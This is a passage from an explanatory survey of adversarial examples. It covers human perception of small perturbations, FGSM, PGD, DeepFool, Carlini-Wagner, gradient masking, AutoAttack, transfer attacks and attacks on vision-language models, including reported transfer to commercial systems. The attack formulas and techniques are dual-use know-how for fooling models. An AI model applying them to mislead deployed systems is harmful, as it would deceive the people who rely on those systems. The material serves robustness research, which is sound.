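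The classifiers failed at perturbations far smaller than those people noticed. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 73.7% of the clean bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% when a strong combination of attacks could change each pixel value by one grey level. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small budgets are more dangerous, especially where a human operator might catch a visible attack. They doubt that an attack at 8 grey levels should count as fully successful.

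Other studies found that changes of 8 grey levels were harder to see. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. In its user study, 26 volunteers saw clean and altered face photographs side by side and said which was altered, or that the two were the same. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8 grey levels and 35% of the time at 4, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

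*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested images from an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw 25 clean and 25 perturbed images in random order and noticed even less, flagging 27.4% of the perturbed ones at 8 grey levels and 42% at 16. They also mislabelled more clean images as perturbed at 8 grey levels, so the 27.4% doesn't show that they could tell the two groups apart.

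Differences between attacks probably explain part of this disagreement. In a second test, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 grey levels, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages are relative rankings, not detection rates, because all 40 images were perturbed and participants had to choose half. Still, they show that a max-norm budget alone doesn't determine how visible a perturbation is. The photographs and instructions also differed between the three studies.

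### Looking for a better measure

Sen and colleagues devised a test that could rule out every pixel norm at once as a measure of what people notice. They altered 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either at random positions or around the eyes. When each value changes by the same amount, every norm gives the two perturbations the same size, so if any norm matched perception, people would notice both at the same strength. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 grey levels, but the scattered change only at 62.

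How visible a change is depends on its pattern as well as its location. When Sen and colleagues moved every value in the panda photograph towards middle grey, which only lowers the contrast, the median participant noticed the change at 9.5 grey levels. FGSM noise also changes every value by about the same amount, but people noticed it at about 4.

Researchers have tried measures that are closer to human vision. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. Sharif and colleagues found cases where SSIM doesn't match human judgment. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy that still showed the same animal had an SSIM of only 0.77. One of the rotated photographs scored 0.36 against its original, although people easily recognize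 it as the same picture.

Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM as a predictor of what people notice, along with the distance between a network's internal responses to the original and altered images. For two barely noticeable changes, that distance was 1.8 for a scatter of red dots on a photograph of a macaw and 13.6 for an adversarial perturbation. The gap is expected, because an attacker chooses the perturbation to have a large effect on the network. The best approximation of what people notice was an unusual norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, but it still varied a lot between perturbations.

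*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) had people score adversarial images. It also rejects norms, but its conclusion is more optimistic because it recommends established measures of image quality as a solid alternative. The results may differ because scoring how bad an image looks is a different task from noticing the first trace of a change. People seem to agree about which images look alike. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants saw up to 20 altered versions of an image and picked the five closest to the original. Their choices were consistent with each other but not with a ranking by the L1 norm.

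*RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both SSIM and LPIPS, a learned measure of the distance between images. As the perturbation grows from 8 to 16 to 32 grey levels, the average SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 to 0.47, and the LPIPS distance rises from 0.09 to 0.24 to 0.40. *RAID* doesn't call even the smallest perturbations imperceptible, because neither measure establishes that people can't see a change.

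Another option, suggested by Sharif and colleagues, is to give each image its own budget. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) raises the budget in steps and stops once a separate network has little confidence in the true label, so images that are easy to attack get small perturbations. But the stopping rule depends on the network's confidence, so a photograph of a smooth sky can still get visible noise if it is hard to attack.

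### When a small norm changes the label

Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still give altered images the right label. They showed 399 people 25 images each, with ten labels to choose from. One group saw clean images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that were about as close to the originals but designed to mislead people as well as the network. The study covered three norms, including L0, which counts the changed pixels.

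| Limit | Images | Correct on clean images | Correct on ordinary adversarial examples | Correct on images designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Max norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For MNIST, a member of the team edited the digits by hand, for example changing a few pixels to turn one digit into another. For CIFAR-10, a program followed the network's gradient while either raising or lowering the SSIM. Both CIFAR-10 limits allow changes of about 20 dB, but people's accuracy at that level ranged from 36% to 89%, depending on the pattern.

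These results show that the norm limit alone doesn't prevent adversarial examples from misleading people. As Sharif and colleagues point out, the results don't show that earlier examples had misled anyone. The max-norm limit was also very loose. Sharif and colleagues took the value 0.1 from the CIFAR-10 experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, who had rescaled their pixel values, so the new limit was probably about twice as large as the original. CIFAR-10 images are so small that even clean ones are hard to recognize. People are much less likely to change their label for a large photograph when no pixel changes by more than 8 grey levels.

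### Perturbations that mislead people at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool networks also affect people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, and put a layer in front of each network that blurs the image much as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 grey levels, so the perturbations were visible. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

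As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped perturbation is just as strong but no longer matches the image, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the images. For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on adversarial images than on the control images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, estimate from this experiment that the adversarial images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

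Poorer image quality can't fully explain the results. In some trials neither label was right, for example when participants had to label an altered image of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. They still chose the label the perturbation was designed to produce more often than chance.

Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time generally still gave the correct label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), stresses how small the effect on people is compared with that on networks, which misclassify the same images with high confidence. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the concern that the noise may have covered details people need. When 50 people judged cats and dogs at the same budget without a time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the control images. Hidden details would also explain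 part of the effect at short viewing times.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess a machine's mistakes, not whether they make the same ones. In most of their eight experiments, participants learned that a machine had labelled an image and tried to pick the label it had given. Many of the images were abstract patterns, not altered versions of clean images, that a network had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel. When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

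The images closest to perturbation-based adversarial examples were 100 altered MNIST digits, with up to 14% of their pixels changed. Participants had to choose one of the nine digits other than the true one. Zhou and Firestone report that 89% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. On the altered digits, the average participant matched the network 16% of the time, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing. A high share of participants can therefore score above chance even when they rarely agree with the network. In an experiment with 48 images and 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches to count as agreeing with the network, so 45% of blindfolded participants would have been counted as agreeing.

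In new experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, participants labelled ten of the abstract patterns. They chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but only 28.5% when the alternatives shared obvious features with the pattern, such as its colour. Guessing would give 25%. For new noise images that the researchers made to fool two networks, agreement was no better than chance. People seem to use colour or shape to rule out unlikely labels, which doesn't require them to see what the network responds to.

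Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda image, even with only two labels to choose from. They attribute this to the limits of eyes and screens rather than to how people recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because people also ignore changes they can plainly see. The panda's perturbation gives their argument some support, because it looks meaningless even at full strength.

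### A small bias without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 grey levels, and gave participants unlimited time. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. One perturbation pushed networks towards a wrong class, such as "cat", and the other towards a different wrong class, such as "truck". Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some rounds and more like a truck in others. They saw the same pair for both questions, so a general preference for the cleaner copy can't explain a difference in their answers.

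At 2 grey levels, participants chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. This small difference from 50% was statistically reliable because there were so many participants, and the bias grew with ε. The bias also appeared in two further experiments with different controls. In another comparison at 16 grey levels, participants responded more to perturbations computed on a network that relies more on shapes. Those perturbations contained more edges, so people may be picking up faint outlines.

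Even perturbations that look like meaningless noise can therefore affect people. But the experiment was designed to detect a very weak influence. Both copies showed the same object, and neither of the two classes was correct, so participants had little to go on besides the perturbations. When they labelled a single altered image, they made few errors, even at 16 grey levels. Zhou and Firestone's doubt about the panda also remains reasonable, because its perturbation was about half as large as the smallest one in this experiment and came from a single network.

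A network that Veerabadran and colleagues hadn't used to compute the perturbations favoured the expected copy 85.3% of the time at 2 grey levels. If the perturbation decided some choices and the rest were coin flips, it would have decided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

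## Repeating the step and using the result against other models

Replacing FGSM's single step with several smaller ones, and computing a new gradient after each, fools the attacked network more often but takes more computation. However, a perturbation that fits one network more closely may affect others less, which matters to an attacker who can't compute the real target's gradients.

### The iterative method and projected gradient descent

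Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, which applies the FGSM step repeatedly:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

α is the step size, and Clip resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the clean image or left the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and chose the number of steps as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε at 16 grey levels, this gives 20 steps. Sixteen would be enough to move a pixel by the full ε, and the other four allow for some changes of direction.

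Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the version that most researchers now use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For a max-norm budget, this is the same clipping as before. For an L2 budget, it shortens a perturbation that has become too long. The main difference from the basic iterative method is the starting point. PGD starts at a random point within the budget, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the best result. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 grey levels with 7 or 20 steps of 2 grey levels each. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and up to 100 steps, with a standard setting of 40 steps of 0.01.

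A small example shows how a second gradient can help. Suppose a two-class classifier has a loss of 0.4 on a clean image, and changing two pixel values by a and b gives a loss of

0.4 + 4a + b − 40ab.

Raising either value alone increases the loss, but the last term lowers it if both rise together. The classifier gives the wrong label once its confidence in the correct one falls below 50%, which happens when the loss exceeds about 0.69. The budget is ε = 0.1. PGD takes steps of 0.05 and starts at the clean image to keep the arithmetic simple.

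At the clean image the derivatives are 4 and 1. Both are positive, so FGSM raises both values by 0.1, and PGD raises both by 0.05. At PGD's new position, the derivatives are 4 − 40 × 0.05 = 2 and 1 − 40 × 0.05 = −1. The second is now negative, so PGD raises the first value again and lowers the second.

| Position | a | b | Loss | Confidence in the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 67% |
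| FGSM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 61% |
| PGD, first step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 58% |
| PGD, second step | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 45% |

FGSM fails and PGD succeeds with the same budget. A third PGD step would move b to −0.05 and a to 0.15, which the projection would reduce to 0.1. A fourth would move b to −0.1, where the loss is 1.1, the highest value the budget allows.

### How much the extra steps add

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks with a budget of 16 grey levels. FGSM caused error rates of 62% to 70%, and the basic iterative method caused 73% to 79%. The iterated attack that aims for the least likely class caused 99% or more, although that is a harder goal. The basic iterative method therefore fell far short of what the budget allowed, which shows that taking many steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

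In tests by Mądry and colleagues, a single step at ε = 0.3 lowered an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, which left little room for extra steps to improve the attack. Extra steps matter more against networks that resist attacks. A CIFAR-10 network that they trained on PGD examples had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. A similarly trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest version of PGD. That version ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, so it needed 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM.

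Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers, but the solutions were about as far apart as random points within the budget. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, so FGSM could not have found them.

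Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better solutions than PGD. The conjecture requires the gradients to be informative, which they were not in Croce and Hein's experiment with rounding errors.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget, but other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the classifier as linear around the current image. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂². With more classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the current class's score and the other class's score by the length of the gap's gradient. It moves to the nearest boundary, computes new gradients and repeats until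 the label changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. On GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's own, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.08. The size comparison favours DeepFool because it fitted each perturbation to its image and minimized the L2 norm, which was also the measure used for the comparison. FGSM used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

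The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses the same approach as the L-BFGS attack but with a different loss. Its L2 version minimizes ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ), where δ is the perturbation and c sets how much the label matters relative to the size of the change. The function L is zero or negative only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. A common choice for L is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the chosen class, with a lower limit of zero. Once the classifier gives the chosen label, L can't fall any further, and the minimization only shrinks the perturbation. As with L-BFGS, the attacker tries several values of c. Setting the lower limit below zero produces high-confidence examples, which go well past the decision boundary. Because L uses the scores from before the softmax, the attack avoids the vanishing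 gradients that very confident softmax outputs cause.

### When a network only looks robust

Gradient masking occurs when a network resists an attack because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist within the allowed perturbation size. FGSM is especially prone to failing this way because it relies on a single gradient.

Defensive distillation is the classic case. The engineer trains one network with a softened softmax, which divides the class scores by a constant, and then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's confidences. This reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that distillation had mainly made the softmax's inputs much larger. Multiplying the logistic classifier's weights by 10 had the same effect in the earlier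 example. When Carlini and Wagner scaled the softmax's inputs back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded on every image. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* classes defensive distillation as a form of gradient masking.

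A gradient can also be a poor guide for an attacker without being small. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that training on single-step examples has a degenerate solution, in which the loss curves so sharply around each clean image that a linear approximation is useless. FGSM then steps in a harmless direction, although harmful directions remain. The results of Kurakin and colleagues fit this explanation. After they trained Inception v3 on single-step examples, its accuracy under perturbations of up to 8 grey levels was 74.5% against the single-step attack used in training, but 3.0% against the iterated version.

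Some results are warning signs, because they would be impossible if the attack always found the worst perturbation:

- One step causes more errors than many steps with the same budget.
- Examples computed on a different network cause more errors than examples computed on the network itself.
- Accuracy stays high even when the budget is large enough to erase the image.

Mądry and colleagues give an example of the last sign. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so any classifier would have to give them all the same label.

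Researchers now usually test defences with a suite of attacks that fail for different reasons. The most common one is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks:

- PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a step size that adjusts automatically.
- The same version of PGD with a loss that doesn't change when an engineer rescales the class scores.
- A search for the smallest sufficient perturbation, similar in spirit to DeepFool.
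- A random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Researchers do not have to tune the attacks for each network, so it is harder to report a high robust accuracy by choosing a weak attack. The result is still only an upper limit, since a stronger attack might lower it.

### What FGSM is still used for

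FGSM alone is no longer a credible test of robustness, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 still build on it. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that attacks designed to transfer are commonly based on its iterated form. Every max-norm PGD step is also an FGSM step with a smaller ε. Because FGSM takes little compute, it serves as a baseline, as in Gorton and Lewis's study of superposition, and helps when an attacker needs many examples quickly, as in the work by Ciosek and colleagues on predicted gradients. Engineers also use it to produce training examples.

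### Fooling a network through another one

An attacker without access to a network's weights can compute an adversarial example on a different network and hope it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST by computing the smallest perturbations they could find for one classifier and running the altered digits through others. Examples from a heavily regularized linear classifier caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% on two small neural networks that made no errors on the clean digits. Random noise more than twice as strong caused error rates of at most 5%.

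Transfer was much weaker in other cases. The larger neural network misclassified 6.6% of the examples made from the smaller one, and the smaller network misclassified 20.3% of those made from the larger. The heavily regularized linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples from the smaller network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the clean digits, so the examples had no visible effect.

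In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half. They computed adversarial examples on a network trained on one half, then tested them on a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half and a network with the same layer sizes trained on the other half.

| Test digits | Errors: different layer sizes, same training images | Errors: same layer sizes, different training images |
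|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, distortion 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, distortion 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, distortion 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to distortion 0.1 | 98% | 43% |

The last row uses the same perturbation directions as the third, but with larger changes. The smallest sufficient perturbation barely crosses the first network's decision boundary, so it easily falls short of another network's, even though its direction is harmful to both. FGSM always uses the full budget, which gives it an advantage in transfer.

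Different networks tend to give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. To test this, they computed FGSM examples on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a much less linear RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and the RBF network were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time.

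The difference supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is far above the 11% expected if a model picked evenly among nine wrong digits. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time when both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model. The agreement could also arise because some pairs of digits look alike, so any model that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover every shared mistake.

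### Why repeated steps transferred worse

Kurakin and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using two copies of Inception v3 with different starting weights, one variant of that network and the newer Inception v4. They computed examples on each network, changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels, and tested them on the other three. They calculated the transfer rate using only photographs that the first network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.

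| Attack | Errors on the attacked network | Transfer rate to other networks | Errors on other networks, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative method | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attack that most often fooled its own network transferred worst to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit by exploiting details of one network's weights that other networks don't share. They concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice for black-box attackers, and that poor transfer gives networks some indirect protection against iterated attacks.

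FGSM's average advantage over the basic iterative method is about 15 percentage points in transfer rate, but only about 5 in errors over all photographs. This is probably because FGSM succeeds on fewer photographs, and those tend to be easy for any network to misclassify. The iterative method also succeeds on harder photographs, which lowers its transfer rate. The error rates in the last column also include mistakes the networks would have made on the clean images.

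Printing the images produced a similar ranking. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photos. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that FGSM examples survived this process best and those aimed at the least likely class survived worst. Iterated attacks make finer changes, which printing and photographing can destroy more easily.

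Momentum made iterated attacks much better at transferring. The attacker keeps a running total g of the gradients and uses its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The constant μ sets how much earlier gradients count. Dividing by the L1 norm gives each new gradient the same weight. If μ is 1 and a pixel value has scaled derivatives of 3 in the first step and −1 in the second, the plain iterative method raises the value and then lowers it. With momentum, the total is 2, so the value keeps rising. The attack is therefore less sensitive to local curvature in one network's loss. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, describes momentum as a widely adopted way to stabilize the updates.

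Researchers have since found other ways to keep a perturbation from fitting one network too closely, such as computing gradients on altered copies of the image (for example, randomly resized and padded ones). In the 2026 benchmark, such transformations substantially improved transfer over momentum alone. According to the benchmark, papers have often unfairly compared these methods with attacks that only change how the gradient is computed.

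Another way is to attack several networks at once. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) disputes the idea of indirect protection, reporting that iterated examples transfer rather easily if the attacker computes them on a group of networks. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) finds that variety within the group matters, since removing whole types of network made the examples transfer less well. However, new architectures keep appearing, so no group can cover every possible target.

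Kurakin and colleagues' finding therefore holds for plain iteration on a single ordinary network, but not for iterated attacks in general. Even without momentum, which attack transfers better can depend on the networks. When Mądry and colleagues computed examples on an independently trained copy of their robust CIFAR-10 network, the original network's accuracy was 67.0% under FGSM and 64.2% under PGD. Neither attack had much effect on it when the examples came from an ordinarily trained copy.

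Techniques for improving transfer don't always help. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that random resizing can weaken examples computed on robust networks, so an evaluator who leaves it on by default may overestimate a defence. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* reports that a considerable gap remains between white-box and black-box success rates.

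### Wrong answers from vision-language models

Small perturbations also affect vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used white-box PGD on two such models, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023 and Llama 3.2 Vision from 2024. They changed only the picture, to raise the model's loss rather than to produce a particular answer. Each test used 500 questions about photographs.

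| Budget in grey levels | LLaVA-1.5, correct answers | Llama 3.2 Vision, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |

A perturbation of two grey levels lowered each model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Fox and colleagues tentatively conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust, because its accuracy fell less at large perturbation budgets. The smaller drop is weak evidence, since the model got most questions wrong even on clean pictures. Meta reports 75.2% accuracy for it on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap between that result and theirs to their own setup, such as the prompt format.

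The table also contains one of the warning signs of a weak attack. Llama 3.2 Vision answered more questions correctly at 128 grey levels than at 8, although the larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows. At 255 grey levels, an attacker could replace the photograph with any other picture, yet LLaVA-1.5 still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. The models are therefore probably less robust than these figures suggest. Fox and colleagues ran 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget, and did not use AutoAttack.

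Longer attacks seem to do more damage. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tested LLaVA with 300 steps and perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, on questions about an object that the attack tried to disguise. Even after the researchers adapted the model to resist perturbations of up to 4 grey levels, only 36.3% of its answers still identified the original object. Adapting it to resist up to 16 grey levels raised this to 79.4%. The questions differ from those of Fox and colleagues, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In examples from *PDA* (2026), which tests a defence based on rephrasing the question, attacked models named the wrong type of soup or colour of clothing, or were wrong about whether it was daytime.

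*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) applied PGD to 200 photographs and traced the effect through every layer of a vision-language model. The attack could corrupt the model's internal representation of a picture without changing its text output. Whether the output changed depended mainly on the part of the model that produces text, which amplified the corrupted signal for some photographs and suppressed it for others.

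Attacks on vision-language models can also transfer. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dong and colleagues in which perturbed images misled Google's Bard in 22% of cases when it described a picture. The same attack succeeded 26% of the time on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE Bot. The attackers had no access to the weights of these commercial systems.

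## Why perturbation-based examples are limited in diversity

A set of adversarial examples can vary in what the images show, in the pattern of the perturbations, and in the wrong labels that the classifier gives. A thousand altered copies of the panda photograph could each have a different perturbation and a different wrong label, but they would all still show one panda in one pose. The limit on content follows from the definition of a perturbation-based adversarial example, while the limits on patterns and labels depend on the attack.

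### Why the content can't change

Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, argues that adversarial examples made by perturbing existing images resemble the originals, which limits their diversity. Tsai admits that this is "not rigorously proved" but considers it obvious.

Under the definitions by Song and colleagues, a perturbation-based example has to lie within ε of a clean image in the set T, while an unrestricted one only has to be an image that people label correctly and the classifier doesn't. Perturbation-based examples are therefore a subset of unrestricted ones. If T contains 10,000 handwritten digits, all perturbation-based examples lie in 10,000 small regions, one around each digit. Under a max-norm limit, two examples made from the same digit can't differ by more than 2ε in any pixel value. If no 7 in T has a long curved crossbar,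 no small perturbation will produce one.

The definitions don't show how much visible variety is lost, because they measure distance in pixel values, and that distance doesn't reliably match the difference people see. The limit also depends on T, since an attacker who wants new content can photograph another panda and run FGSM on the new picture. Tsai's argument is therefore strongest for a fixed collection of clean images, such as a standard test set.

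The region around a single photograph contains an enormous number of images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. If each value can fall by one grey level, stay the same or rise by one, there are 3^150,528 possible images, a number with more than 71,000 digits (there are somewhat fewer images if some values are already at 0 or 255). Even if only a tiny fraction of them fool the classifier, the attacker has more adversarial examples than any computer could store, but people would see the same photograph in all of them.

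### The same kind of noise

FGSM has no random element, so it always returns the same perturbation for a given image, label, model and ε. Changing ε scales the pattern but doesn't change its shape, except where pixel values are clipped. On an ImageNet network, an attacker can also target each of the 999 wrong labels, which gives at most 1,000 patterns per photograph.

Several researchers have complained that the perturbation patterns look alike. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, write that earlier attacks often gave "qualitatively uniform results", with noise concentrated at the pixels where the gradient is largest. The description of concentrated noise doesn't fit FGSM, which changes every pixel value by the same amount. Zhou, Tsang and Yin state in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (2019), and again in *LADDER* (2022), that attacks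 on pixel values often produce only "repeating patterns". Their method changes a network's internal features instead of the pixels and uses a second network to turn the altered features back into an image. All three papers use the complaint to motivate a new method, and none reports a measurement of how similar the older perturbations are.

Better evidence comes from universal perturbations, single patterns that change a network's label for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build one as follows:

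1. Start with a perturbation of zero and a set of training photographs.
2. Add the current perturbation to the first photograph. If the label changes, go on to the next photograph.
3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that pushes this photograph across the decision boundary, and add it to the perturbation.
4. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, project it back.
5. Go through the photographs repeatedly until the perturbation changes enough of the labels.

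The resulting perturbations, computed from 10,000 training photographs and limited to 10 grey levels, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, the figure was 78.9%. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Very different photographs evidently share harmful directions. An attacker can therefore succeed with almost no variety in the noise, although this doesn't prove that FGSM's perturbations for two photographs resemble each other.

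Universal perturbations aren't unique. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet by putting the training photographs in a different order each time. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.1, where 0 means the patterns are perpendicular, and they conclude that the perturbations are diverse. But they also note that the five show a similar pattern, and *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) finds that such perturbations look very much alike.

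Perturbations that are perpendicular, and therefore independent in the mathematical sense, can still look alike. If one image contains smooth wavy stripes and another contains the same stripes shifted by a quarter of the distance between peaks, the cosine similarity of the two patterns is zero, but anyone would call them the same pattern.

### Counting the harmful directions

FGSM's formula selects only the best perturbation, but many others may work. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a network on the same image. It limited the perturbations' L2 norm and used the same linear approximation of the loss as FGSM.

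Let g be the input gradient, and suppose that the classifier changes its label once the loss has risen by γ. The best perturbation of length ε points along the gradient and raises the linearized loss by ε‖g‖₂. A perturbation at an angle to the gradient raises it by this amount times the cosine of the angle, so it succeeds if the cosine is at least γ / (ε‖g‖₂). For any set of perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1. The largest possible number of successful perpendicular directions is therefore

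k = (ε‖g‖₂ / γ)²,

rounded down, and never more than the number of pixel values. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a set of this size always exists. If the best perturbation raises the loss by exactly the required amount, there is one direction. If it raises the loss by five times as much as necessary, there are 25.

They tested the method on pairs of MNIST networks, computing the directions on one network and trying them on another. They also drew random perturbations from the space that the directions span:

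| Networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second | Random combinations that fool the first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% / 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% / 63% |

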